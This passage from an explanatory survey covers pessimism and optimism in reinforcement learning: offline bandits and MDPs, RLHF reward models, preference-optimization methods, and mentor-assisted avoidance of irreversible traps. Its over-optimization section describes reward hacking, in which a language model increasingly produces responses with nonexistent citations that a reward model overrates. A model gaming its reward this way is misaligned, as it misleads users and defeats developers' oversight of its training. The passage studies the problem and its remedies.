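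The researchers then deployed the models for 3,000 or 300,000 rounds, with 200 runs of each setting. When one of the alternatives was better than the old model, pessimism earned more in the short deployment and optimism earned more in the long one. That alternative had been trained on a representative sample, which a company might not have. When the old model was the best, pessimism earned more at both lengths. OTO came close to the better of the two in each case and was almost identical to it with α = 0.3 or 1. Always using the model with the lowest loss on the held-out log did worse than all three algorithms.

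### Policies that remember

OTO updates its averages during deployment but follows a rule its designers fixed in advance. A Bayesian agent can instead work out before deployment how to respond to whatever it later observes.

Suppose the agent is certain that B's mean is either 0.9 or 0.5, and gives 0.9 a probability of 0.1. B's expected reward is then 0.54, so an agent that must commit to one arm picks A. An agent with memory can try B ten times and keep it only if at least eight trials succeed. It will keep B 93% of the time if the mean is 0.9 and 5% of the time if the mean is 0.5. With this test, trying B gives a higher expected total reward than always choosing A after about 36 rounds, instead of 387.

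*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to MDPs. (This is a different Ghosh from the one who studied misspecified linear bandits.) The log leaves the agent with a posterior over possible MDPs. The agent's expected reward is the same as if someone drew an MDP from that posterior at the start of each episode without telling the agent which one. This makes the problem partially observable, so the best policy depends on both the current state and how the agent's beliefs have changed during the episode.

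The proof that memory can make a very large difference uses a long corridor. A robot starts in the middle, n steps from each end, and receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it finds the exit. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and the log contains no visits to the ends. A robot with memory walks to one end and, if the exit isn't there, walks to the other. This takes n steps if the exit is at the first end and 3n if it is at the second, for an average of 2n.

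A policy without memory must use the same probabilities for left and right every time it reaches a given position, even after it has checked one end. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any such policy needs at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, this is at least 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the robot with memory. A robot that chose its direction by coin toss would need about 30,000. The ratio of steps needed without memory to steps needed with it grows without limit as the corridor gets longer.

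This is a strong argument against fixed policies, including pessimistic ones, but not against caution itself. A pessimistic agent with memory would also walk to one end and then the other to limit its worst case, and it would never need more than 3n steps. The comparison also relies on the agent's own posterior. If that posterior is wrong, the best policy under it may do badly in the real environment.

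Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate posterior over environments cannot be obtained in most applications. Their algorithm, APE-V, instead trains several value functions and a policy that takes as input the weight currently given to each value function. During deployment, it lowers the weight of a value function whose predictions are inconsistent with the rewards and states the agent observes.

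In one test, an agent had to find the one unlocked door among four, using a picture that it might misclassify. A fixed policy that picked the wrong door kept trying it, while APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its value functions was right. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes, compared with 75% for a conservative method. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on the D4RL benchmark "relatively minor" and suggest that the benchmark's datasets seldom leave the agent with several clearly different hypotheses.

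### NEUBAY

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach with an algorithm named NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment on logged data and treats them as samples from a posterior. It then trains a policy with memory to maximize average reward across simulations from these models, without a penalty for uncertainty.

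The first illustration has two arms and 100 rounds. Arm 0 succeeds half the time, and the log contains no trials of arm 1. The models' predictions for arm 0 are close together, and those for arm 1 differ about ten times as much. With a large enough penalty for this disagreement, the agent always plays arm 0. Without the penalty, the agent tries arm 1 briefly and then settles on whichever arm looks better. This agent does slightly worse than the cautious one if arm 1 is worse than arm 0, and much better if arm 1 is clearly better.

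Without the penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the log in larger tasks. NEUBAY reduces this error with long simulations. It estimates an action's value as the sum of the simulated rewards over H steps, plus γᴴ times the estimated value of the final state. The final state's value is the part most likely to be overestimated, and a longer simulation gives it less weight. With γ = 0.99, overestimating it by 20 adds 19 to the total after five steps, 1.5 after 256 steps and 0.1 after 512.

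But a long simulation can drift from reality as small model errors build up. NEUBAY stops a simulation when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere on the logged data. It also normalizes values inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, while earlier methods typically used no more than 20.

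Performance depended heavily on the rule for stopping simulations. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to a level of disagreement that a tenth of the logged data exceeded, the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on 7 of 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on 3 of them. The best conservative methods still scored higher across whole benchmarks. The last two rows of the table compare NEUBAY with the best of the other methods that use a learned model.

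| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results depended on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On one of the 15, hopper-medium, it scored 54.2, while the best other method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score there to 105.8, but the best penalty size varied by dataset, and in AntMaze penalties made the results worse.

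Ni and colleagues also trained a version of NEUBAY without memory. Removing memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four AntMaze datasets used for this test, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory is therefore essential in some tasks, but it does not explain all of NEUBAY's performance.

### When the candidates or the posterior are wrong

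OTO keeps a separate average for each arm, so it has no approximation error, but it assumes that each arm's rewards have the same distribution in the log and in deployment. Suppose A's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.40 after the log ends. OTO never lowers an arm's lower bound, so A's stays at 0.464 no matter how many failures follow. If B's true rate is 0.5, B needs about 5,800 trials before its lower bound exceeds A's. In a problem with too many actions for separate averages, OTO would need bounds from a shared model, and those bounds can exclude the true values.

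The Bayesian agent that tests B ten times relies more heavily on its candidates. It can decide after so few trials because it assumes that B's mean is either 0.5 or 0.9. If the true mean is 0.75, the agent drops B about 47% of the time and then loses 0.15 in every round. The slower optimist would almost certainly keep B.

Memory does not help an agent discover something all its candidates exclude. The robot that models its three pressure settings with straight lines would still have no reason to try the middle one. Similarly, APE-V can only shift weight among the value functions it already has.

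For an action missing from the log, the posterior comes entirely from the prior. In NEUBAY's two-arm example, the models' predictions for arm 1 happened to spread above and below 0.5. If they had all been well below 0.5, the agent would have had no reason to try that arm. The stopping rule also assumes that the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. Ni and colleagues found an encouraging rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and accumulated error on one dataset, but a correlation can be high even if the models share some large errors.

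The benchmark scores also depend on information that a deployed agent would not have. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is also how the rival methods are tuned. They suggest choosing the settings by performance under the learned posterior instead, but if that posterior is wrong, the chosen settings could be wrong too.

The choice also depends on how long the agent keeps its memory. APE-V resets its weights at the start of every episode, and NEUBAY's policy uses only information from the current episode. If an agent with the ten-trial test lost its results every 30 rounds, trying B would never be worthwhile, even in a deployment that lasted for years.

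## Optimism and pessimism about learned reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human preferences, poses the same choice in a much larger problem. The prompt is the context of a bandit problem, each possible response is an action, and the reward is the quality of the response. Because nobody can write that reward as a formula, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

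Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. The fitted rewards are only approximate, and every dataset covers only a tiny part of all possible responses.

### The KL-regularized objective

Developers rarely maximize the estimated reward R alone. They start from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and charge the policy π for departing from it:

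J(π) = average of R under π − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. A larger η makes departures cheaper. (Many papers write 1/η as β, which in earlier sections set the width of confidence intervals.)

The best policy has a simple form, which Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, derive for any reward function. For a given prompt, let

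π_R(a) = π_ref(a) exp(ηR(a)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(a) = (1/η)[log(π_R(a)/π_ref(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_R).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π_R, so π_R is the best policy. For example, if one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 1%, and all others have a reward of 0, the best policy gives that response a probability of 2.7% with η = 1 and 60% with η = 5.

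The KL penalty resembles pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the reference model often produces. But it doesn't depend on how much data the reward model has about a response, so it is not a confidence bound.

### Over-optimization

Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5, and 9.9% are good, with a true reward of 0.8. The remaining 0.1% cite sources that don't exist. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model gives them 1 because they look thorough. It gives every other response its true reward.

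| η | Share of responses with false citations | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.16 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. Later it replaces good responses with ones that contain false citations, so the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking. It is a form of the selection effect, but the error here is systematic, so averaging away all the noise would not remove it.

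The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found a predictable relationship between the strength of optimization and the gap between estimated and true reward. According to the survey, over-optimization can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

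Over-optimization also happens without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest estimated reward. In the example above, responses with a false citation get the highest estimated reward, so the system returns one whenever the N responses include one. The chance of this is 1% for N = 10 and 40% for N = 512.

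In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this with the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Selecting answers by reward model alone gave 79.3% accuracy at the best N, but 71.5% at N = 512.

### From ensembles to single-model penalties

An early remedy for reward hacking was to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagreed. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 conference paper cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that correcting a reward model for a single bias redirects the optimization pressure instead of removing it.

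Yu and colleagues use a penalty that needs only one reward model. Their method, which they call caution, reverses a technique from online learning that gives agents a bonus for visiting states they find hard to predict. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and record the internal features it computes for each response at a chosen layer.
2. Train a smaller network to predict those features, using ordinary responses that the language model gave to training prompts.
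3. For each of the N new responses, measure the squared error of that prediction. The error should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the estimated reward, and return the response with the highest result.

The table gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty works on unfamiliar problems.

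| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best. The gains there seem to come more from avoiding strange responses than from estimating reward better.

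The penalty's weight also matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 20% and 81.0% with a weight of 80%. When the predicted features came from a random network instead of the reward model, this accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a simplified linear setting, under conditions they describe as fairly strong. In general, the penalized score is a valid lower bound only if the prediction error is large wherever the reward model overrates a response. If the reward model overrates long answers and the language model often gives them, the prediction error on those answers will be small because they are typical, and the penalty will not correct their scores.

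### Chi-squared regularization

Another way to be pessimistic is to penalize the policy more heavily for making rare responses common. Let w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a), and let e(a) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response a. The estimated reward exceeds the true reward by the average of w(a)e(a) over the reference model's responses, which is at most

√(average of w²) × √(average of e²).

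Both averages are over the reference model's responses. The average of w² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref, so limiting this divergence also limits over-optimization. It plays the same role as the coverage coefficient C in the bounds for fixed data. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of w, so it can stay small even when a few responses have become hundreds of times more likely.

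Subtracting κ/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the average reward, in place of the KL penalty, gives a different best policy:

w(a) = max(0, (R(a) − c)/κ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio w now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

In the example with false citations, κ = 0.03 gives c = 0.502. Good responses become about 10 times as likely as under the reference model, and false citations about 17 times. The policy produces false citations 1.7% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.79. With the KL penalty, no η gives an average above about 0.68. But κ still has to suit the problem, since with κ = 0.001 false citations make up 21% of responses and the average true reward falls to 0.63.

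The example favors this method because good responses are 99 times more common than false citations. If an excellent response were as rare as a false citation, a penalty based only on rarity would be the same for both. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which has strong theoretical guarantees and keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the base model's. They argue that it is too conservative in practice because it also rejects unusual responses that really are better.

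### Optimism when people can label new responses

In online RLHF, developers can collect new preferences on the model's own responses. These can correct the score of an overrated response, but only if the annotators notice the fault. For example, a response may score highly because earlier annotators didn't check its false citations. If the new annotators don't check them either, their comparisons will support the high score.

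Many online methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. As shown above, R(a) equals (1/η) log(π_R(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant shared by all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the preferences. Online DPO alternates between fitting the policy and collecting preferences on responses drawn from it. Its exploration is passive, since it tries new responses only when the current policy happens to produce them.

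*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that passive exploration can be extremely slow. In its example, there are two responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. If η is above about 11.5, then with constant probability online DPO loses at least 1/8 in each of the first ½exp(η/8) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds for η = 100.

Such a rare response can still be worth finding when η is large. If η = 100 and the reference model gives the response once in 268,000 responses, a policy that always gives it incurs a KL penalty of log(268,000)/100, or 0.125. This is much smaller than the gain in reward if the response's reward is 1 and the alternative's is 0.

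Their own algorithm, XPO, collects one response from the current policy and one from the reference model in each round, and asks for a preference between them. It then minimizes

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(a) over the reference model's responses so far).

The added term shifts probability away from responses the reference model has already given and toward others. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy efficiently under certain exploration conditions, even if the reference model rarely produces the best responses.

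Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, explain why a term like this is optimistic. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function that minimizes

ℓ(R) − s × α × J\*(R),

where ℓ(R) measures how badly R fits the preferences and J\*(R) is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective if R is correct. With s = 1, VPO favors reward functions that promise a high value, which is optimism for online learning. With s = −1, it favors those that promise a low value, which is pessimism for a fixed dataset.

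Preferences do not determine the overall level of R, so Cen and colleagues set its average over a fixed "calibration" policy to zero. For each prompt,

R(a) − (1/η) log(π_R(a)/π_ref(a)) = (1/η) log Z,

which is the same for every response. Averaging the left-hand side over π_R gives J\*(R). Averaging it over the calibration policy must give the same number, and R then drops out because its average is zero. Therefore

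J\*(R) = −(1/η) × average of log(π_R/π_ref) under the calibration policy.

A reward function implies a high value when its best policy is unlikely to produce the calibration policy's responses. Optimistic VPO therefore trains the language model to make those responses less likely, while pessimistic VPO makes them more likely. Neither version requires a confidence interval for a neural network.

### How much the optimistic methods gained

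Xie and colleagues report that XPO used "significantly less preference data" to match DPO variants that don't explore systematically, but they describe the evaluation as preliminary. Cen and colleagues compared VPO with iterative DPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model, collecting new preferences from another model between iterations. The first two columns of results give win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent and adjusted for response length, and the last two give average scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

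| Iteration | DPO, wins | VPO, wins | DPO, MT-Bench | VPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO gained two percentage points on AlpacaEval after the first iteration, but DPO caught up by the second. VPO was slightly ahead on MT-Bench in the later iterations. The DPO results came from an earlier study, so small gaps may reflect differences in how the two groups ran their experiments. Optimism may have saved some data here, but there is little sign that it led to a better final model.

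The evidence for the pessimistic version is clearer. Cen and colleagues trained three language models on a fixed set of preferences for science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped substantially after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

### Does the KL penalty make optimism unnecessary?

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an agent with a KL-regularized objective can learn efficiently without optimism or pessimism. Their online algorithm fits a reward function, uses the policy π_R for that function without an exploration bonus, and compares one response from this policy with one from the reference model. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. If a fixed dataset covers the reference model's responses, the greedy method needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to keep the loss within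 ε.

Two properties of the objective explain this. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, π_R gives every response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability. Any response that a candidate policy gives with substantial probability will therefore soon appear among the reference model's responses. Second, a small error in the rewards changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas a tiny error can make an ordinary greedy agent switch completely to a wrong action. Near the best policy, the loss is of order η times the squared error, so an estimation error of 1/√t in round t leads to a loss of order η/t. Over T rounds, these losses add up to about η log T.

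Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But they still assume that the true preference function is among the candidates.

The greedy bound includes a factor of exp(η), which is 2.7 for η = 1, about 22,000 for η = 10 and over 10⁴³ for η = 100. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that passive exploration is exponentially slow when η is large. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six actions and η = 1, the greedy agent's regret was only slightly higher than the optimist's. Optimism is therefore least useful when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. The VPO guarantee also depends exponentially on η, with a factor of exp(2 + η) when the scale constant is 1, but Xie and colleagues avoid this dependence.

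In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) measures only the reward lost by giving the response that the learned reward ranks first. Under this criterion, the greedy online method's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With a fixed dataset of the reference model's responses, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Kang assumes that one of the candidate reward functions is the true one, and that every candidate scores its best response above all others by some minimum margin. The first assumption fails if all the candidates overrate false citations, and the top-ranked response can then stay wrong forever.

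### What a wrong reward class costs

Hong and colleagues drop the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. Their algorithm for contextual bandits, MR-KL-UCB, observes numerical rewards instead of preferences. In each round it does the following:

1. Fit a reward function from the class by least squares.
2. Add a bonus of βU(x, a) + ε to the estimate for each response a to prompt x, capping the bonus at 1. U measures how much the candidates can still disagree about this response, given how closely they agree on past data.
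3. Limit the resulting rewards to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Draw a response from the policy π_R for these optimistic rewards.

The ε in the bonus is the approximation error, as in the widened confidence sets for linear bandits. Hong and colleagues state that, with high probability, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

η[d log(NT/δ) + Tε²],

where N is the number of candidates and d measures the complexity of the class. With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the second term is only 0.001 per round. In an ordinary linear bandit with 100 features, the corresponding term was ε√d, or 0.1.

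The square comes from the same property that helps the greedy agent, but the bound may be too tight. The proof, in a supplement that may not have been peer reviewed, bounds the sum of squared uncertainty widths by order d. For such widths, the sum is normally of order λd, where the theorem requires λ to be at least of order Tε². Restoring this factor would make the misspecification term ηdε² per round, ignoring logarithms. With d = 100, this is 0.1 for η = 10 and 0.01 for η = 1, so the advantage over an ordinary linear bandit would remain only for small η.

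For MDPs with H steps, the stated misspecification term is of order ηH³ε² per episode. With H = 20, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, ηH³ε² is 8, out of a possible reward of 20. Both algorithms require ε as an input, although Hong and colleagues suggest running several copies with different assumed values of ε and choosing among them.

The bounds also measure regret against the best KL-regularized policy, which may rarely choose an excellent response if that response is rare under the reference model. Suppose a million responses are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0. With η = 10, the best regularized policy gives that response only about 2% of the time, so an agent that never finds it has almost no regret.

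Finally, ε is the reward model's largest error on any response, however rare. In the example with false citations, ε is 1, although the reward model scores 99.9% of the reference model's responses exactly right. The misspecification term is then at least η per round, which is uninformative when η is 1 or more because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues leave open the case of heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are not especially rare, and note that KL regularization alone can fail there.

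## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A trap is a state from which an agent can't recover lost reward, whatever it does afterwards. If a robot breaks its only gripper, for example, it loses the current parcel and all later ones, whereas a poor grip loses only one parcel. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it.

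In the first environment of Kosoy's example, action a earns 1 per round, and action b leads to a state where every reward is 0 forever. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses b first with probability q. It loses everything with probability q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them its expected loss is at least half the available reward. More data can't reduce this loss, because the first action determines whether the agent is trapped.

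### How the usual guarantees exclude traps

The guarantees for optimism rely on an assumption that rules out this problem. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, measures how recoverable an MDP is by its diameter D. This is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. The regret of the paper's algorithm, UCRL2, is at most of order DS√(AT) for S states, A actions and T steps, ignoring logarithms. If a technician replaces a broken gripper within 50 steps, D might be about 50, but if nobody replaces it, D is infinite and the bound is useless.

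UCB-VI instead starts every episode from a fresh state, so damage lasts at most one episode. A third approach compares the agent with the best policy from the state it has reached. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that, by this standard, every policy is optimal once the agent is in a trap, because no other policy would do better there.

This last standard can even require an agent to take fatal risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, since any action it neglects could be the best one in some environment. If no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent will either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy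 itself.

An agent that keeps exploring may survive for a very long time. Suppose it makes a random trial with probability 1/t in round t, and 1% of such trials are fatal. Its chance of destruction is about 13% over a million rounds and reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ rounds. But the chance still approaches certainty, whereas the same schedule of random trials is harmless in a bandit.

Optimism can also fail when the agent's model includes states it can never reach. UCRL2 assumes that an unvisited state offers the highest possible reward, so the agent may keep looking for a way to an unreachable state and have linear regret. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, address this with an algorithm called TUCRL. Once the agent has tried an action in a state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t, TUCRL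 rules out transitions from that state and action to states the agent has never visited. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and t = 40,000 steps, the threshold is about 32 tries. TUCRL's regret guarantee still requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps.

### When a longer deployment does not help

Suppose a trial succeeds with probability p, and success gains g in each of the T remaining rounds. If failure costs a fixed amount L, the expected gain from trying is

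pgT − (1 − p)L.

This is positive for any p above zero if T is large enough, which is why the recoverable trials of arm B had a break-even horizon. If failure instead costs r in every remaining round, the expected gain is

T[pg − (1 − p)r].

Now T multiplies both terms, so trying is worthwhile only if pg > (1 − p)r, or equivalently p > r/(g + r), whatever the horizon. Discounting doesn't change the condition either, because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

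For example, a robot earns 0.6 per round, and a modification to its gripper would either raise this to 0.9 or destroy the gripper. Here g = 0.3 and r = 0.6, so the modification is worth trying only if its chance of success is above two thirds.

| Chance of success | Expected gain over 100 rounds | Over 10,000 rounds | Over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15 | −1,500 | −150,000 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 300 | 30,000 |
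| 0.9 | 21 | 2,100 | 210,000 |

Small risks also add up over repeated trials. The optimist in the earlier example tried arm B up to 129 more times, for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.3 per round. If each of those trials had one chance in a thousand of breaking the gripper, it would break about 12% of the time. The expected loss would be about 0.07 per remaining round, more than twice the expected gain of 0.03, so the experiment would lower the average reward however many rounds remained.

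The horizon matters again if the robot can get advice. Suppose the modification has a 50% chance of success, and a technician can determine in advance whether it will work, but consulting the technician reduces the robot's total reward by 30 units. The robot makes the modification only if it will work, so its expected gain is 0.15T − 30, which is positive when T exceeds 200 rounds. An agent that can't learn from its own fatal mistakes therefore has good reason to ask someone who knows more.

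### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy believed to be safe. The agent has a posterior over models of the environment and another over models of the mentor's behavior. In each round it does the following:

1. Rank the environment models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed level β. (This β is not the width of a confidence interval.)
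2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value under those models. That worst-case value is the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one environment model and one mentor model from the posteriors, and calculate what following the mentor would be worth if both were true.
4. Let the mentor act if this value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

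Suppose the robot has four models of its hard grip, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of the hard grip | Posterior probability | Value of soft grip | Value of hard grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wears the gripper slowly | 30% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Tears some parcels | 7% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Breaks the gripper | 3% | 0.60 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent keeps the first two models and prefers the hard grip, whose worst value is 0.65. With β = 0.95, it keeps three models and prefers the soft grip. If the agent is sure that the mentor would use the hard grip, and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, it lets the mentor act in about 7% of rounds.

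Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses by coin toss between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. But the proof compares the two policies from whatever state the agent has reached, so on its own it doesn't rule out that the agent has already fallen into a trap.

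A separate theorem limits the probability that the agent ever causes, by its own action, an event E that has never happened. The proof pairs the true model with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio c of the twin's posterior probability to the true model's stays constant. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin among the models it considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, as long as the model class is rich enough to contain the twin.

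The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior probability of the true model. With c = 0.01 and w = 0.001, keeping this bound at 1% requires β = 0.9999999. If the mentor acts at the start until w rises to 0.5, β = 0.99995 is enough.

These results assume that the candidates include the true environment and that the mentor models include the mentor's policy. If the true environment is missing, so is its twin, and evidence from ordinary rounds can eliminate other models that predict a disaster. Suppose a model in which the hard grip is harmless fits those rounds better than one in which it is fatal, by an average factor of 1.01 per round. If the two models start with equal weights, the second one's probability falls below one in ten million after about 1,600 rounds, so even an agent with β = 0.9999999 could discard it.

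A finite class can avoid this if every model has a twin for E with the same prior probability. With 1,000 such pairs, at least one twin has a probability of 1/2,000 or more until E happens, even if every model is wrong. An agent with β above 0.9995 would therefore always take at least one twin into account. The agent would still have no guarantee of earning as much as its mentor, and no protection from events for which the class has no twins.

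The mentor also has to remain available, because although the probability of asking for help approaches zero, there is no date after which the agent no longer needs it. The theorem doesn't cover harm that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealization, because computing its posterior is intractable except for very simple model classes. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

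### Other ways to use a mentor

Kosoy's agent considers a finite number of hypotheses about both the environment and an adviser. It can delegate to the adviser, and it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If the adviser never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability, then for an effective horizon of a million steps, the agent's regret is of order 32,000 and it delegates about 32 times. These figures leave out constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

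An agent can also ask a mentor for help without a posterior over environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if the set of policies the mentor might follow is too complex, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. For simpler sets, the paper gives an algorithm whose total added risk and rate of asking both go to zero as the horizon grows.

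*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to earning reward in MDPs with traps. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the nearest state in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The agent needs no model of the environment, but its candidate policies must include the mentor's actual policy, so it still relies on a form of realizability.

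Asking the mentor only in unfamiliar states still requires many questions when n, the number of dimensions that describe a state, is large. Over T rounds, the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, ignoring constants. The method also assumes that an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar state. If the robot's sensors don't register damp, a damp box can look identical to a dry one, and the robot may crush it with a grip the mentor chose for dry cardboard.

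### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

An agent can explore without a mentor if it has a separate measure of safety and starts with some actions known to be safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses optimism to look for reward and pessimism to decide what it may try. It models unknown functions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every setting. A common version works as follows:

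1. Measure reward and safety at a setting known to be safe.
2. Compute confidence intervals for both at every other setting.
3. Allow only settings whose lower bound on safety is above the required level.
4. Among these, find the settings that could still be the best, judging by their upper bounds on reward, and those where a good result could show that further settings are safe.
5. Try the one with the widest interval, update the intervals and repeat.

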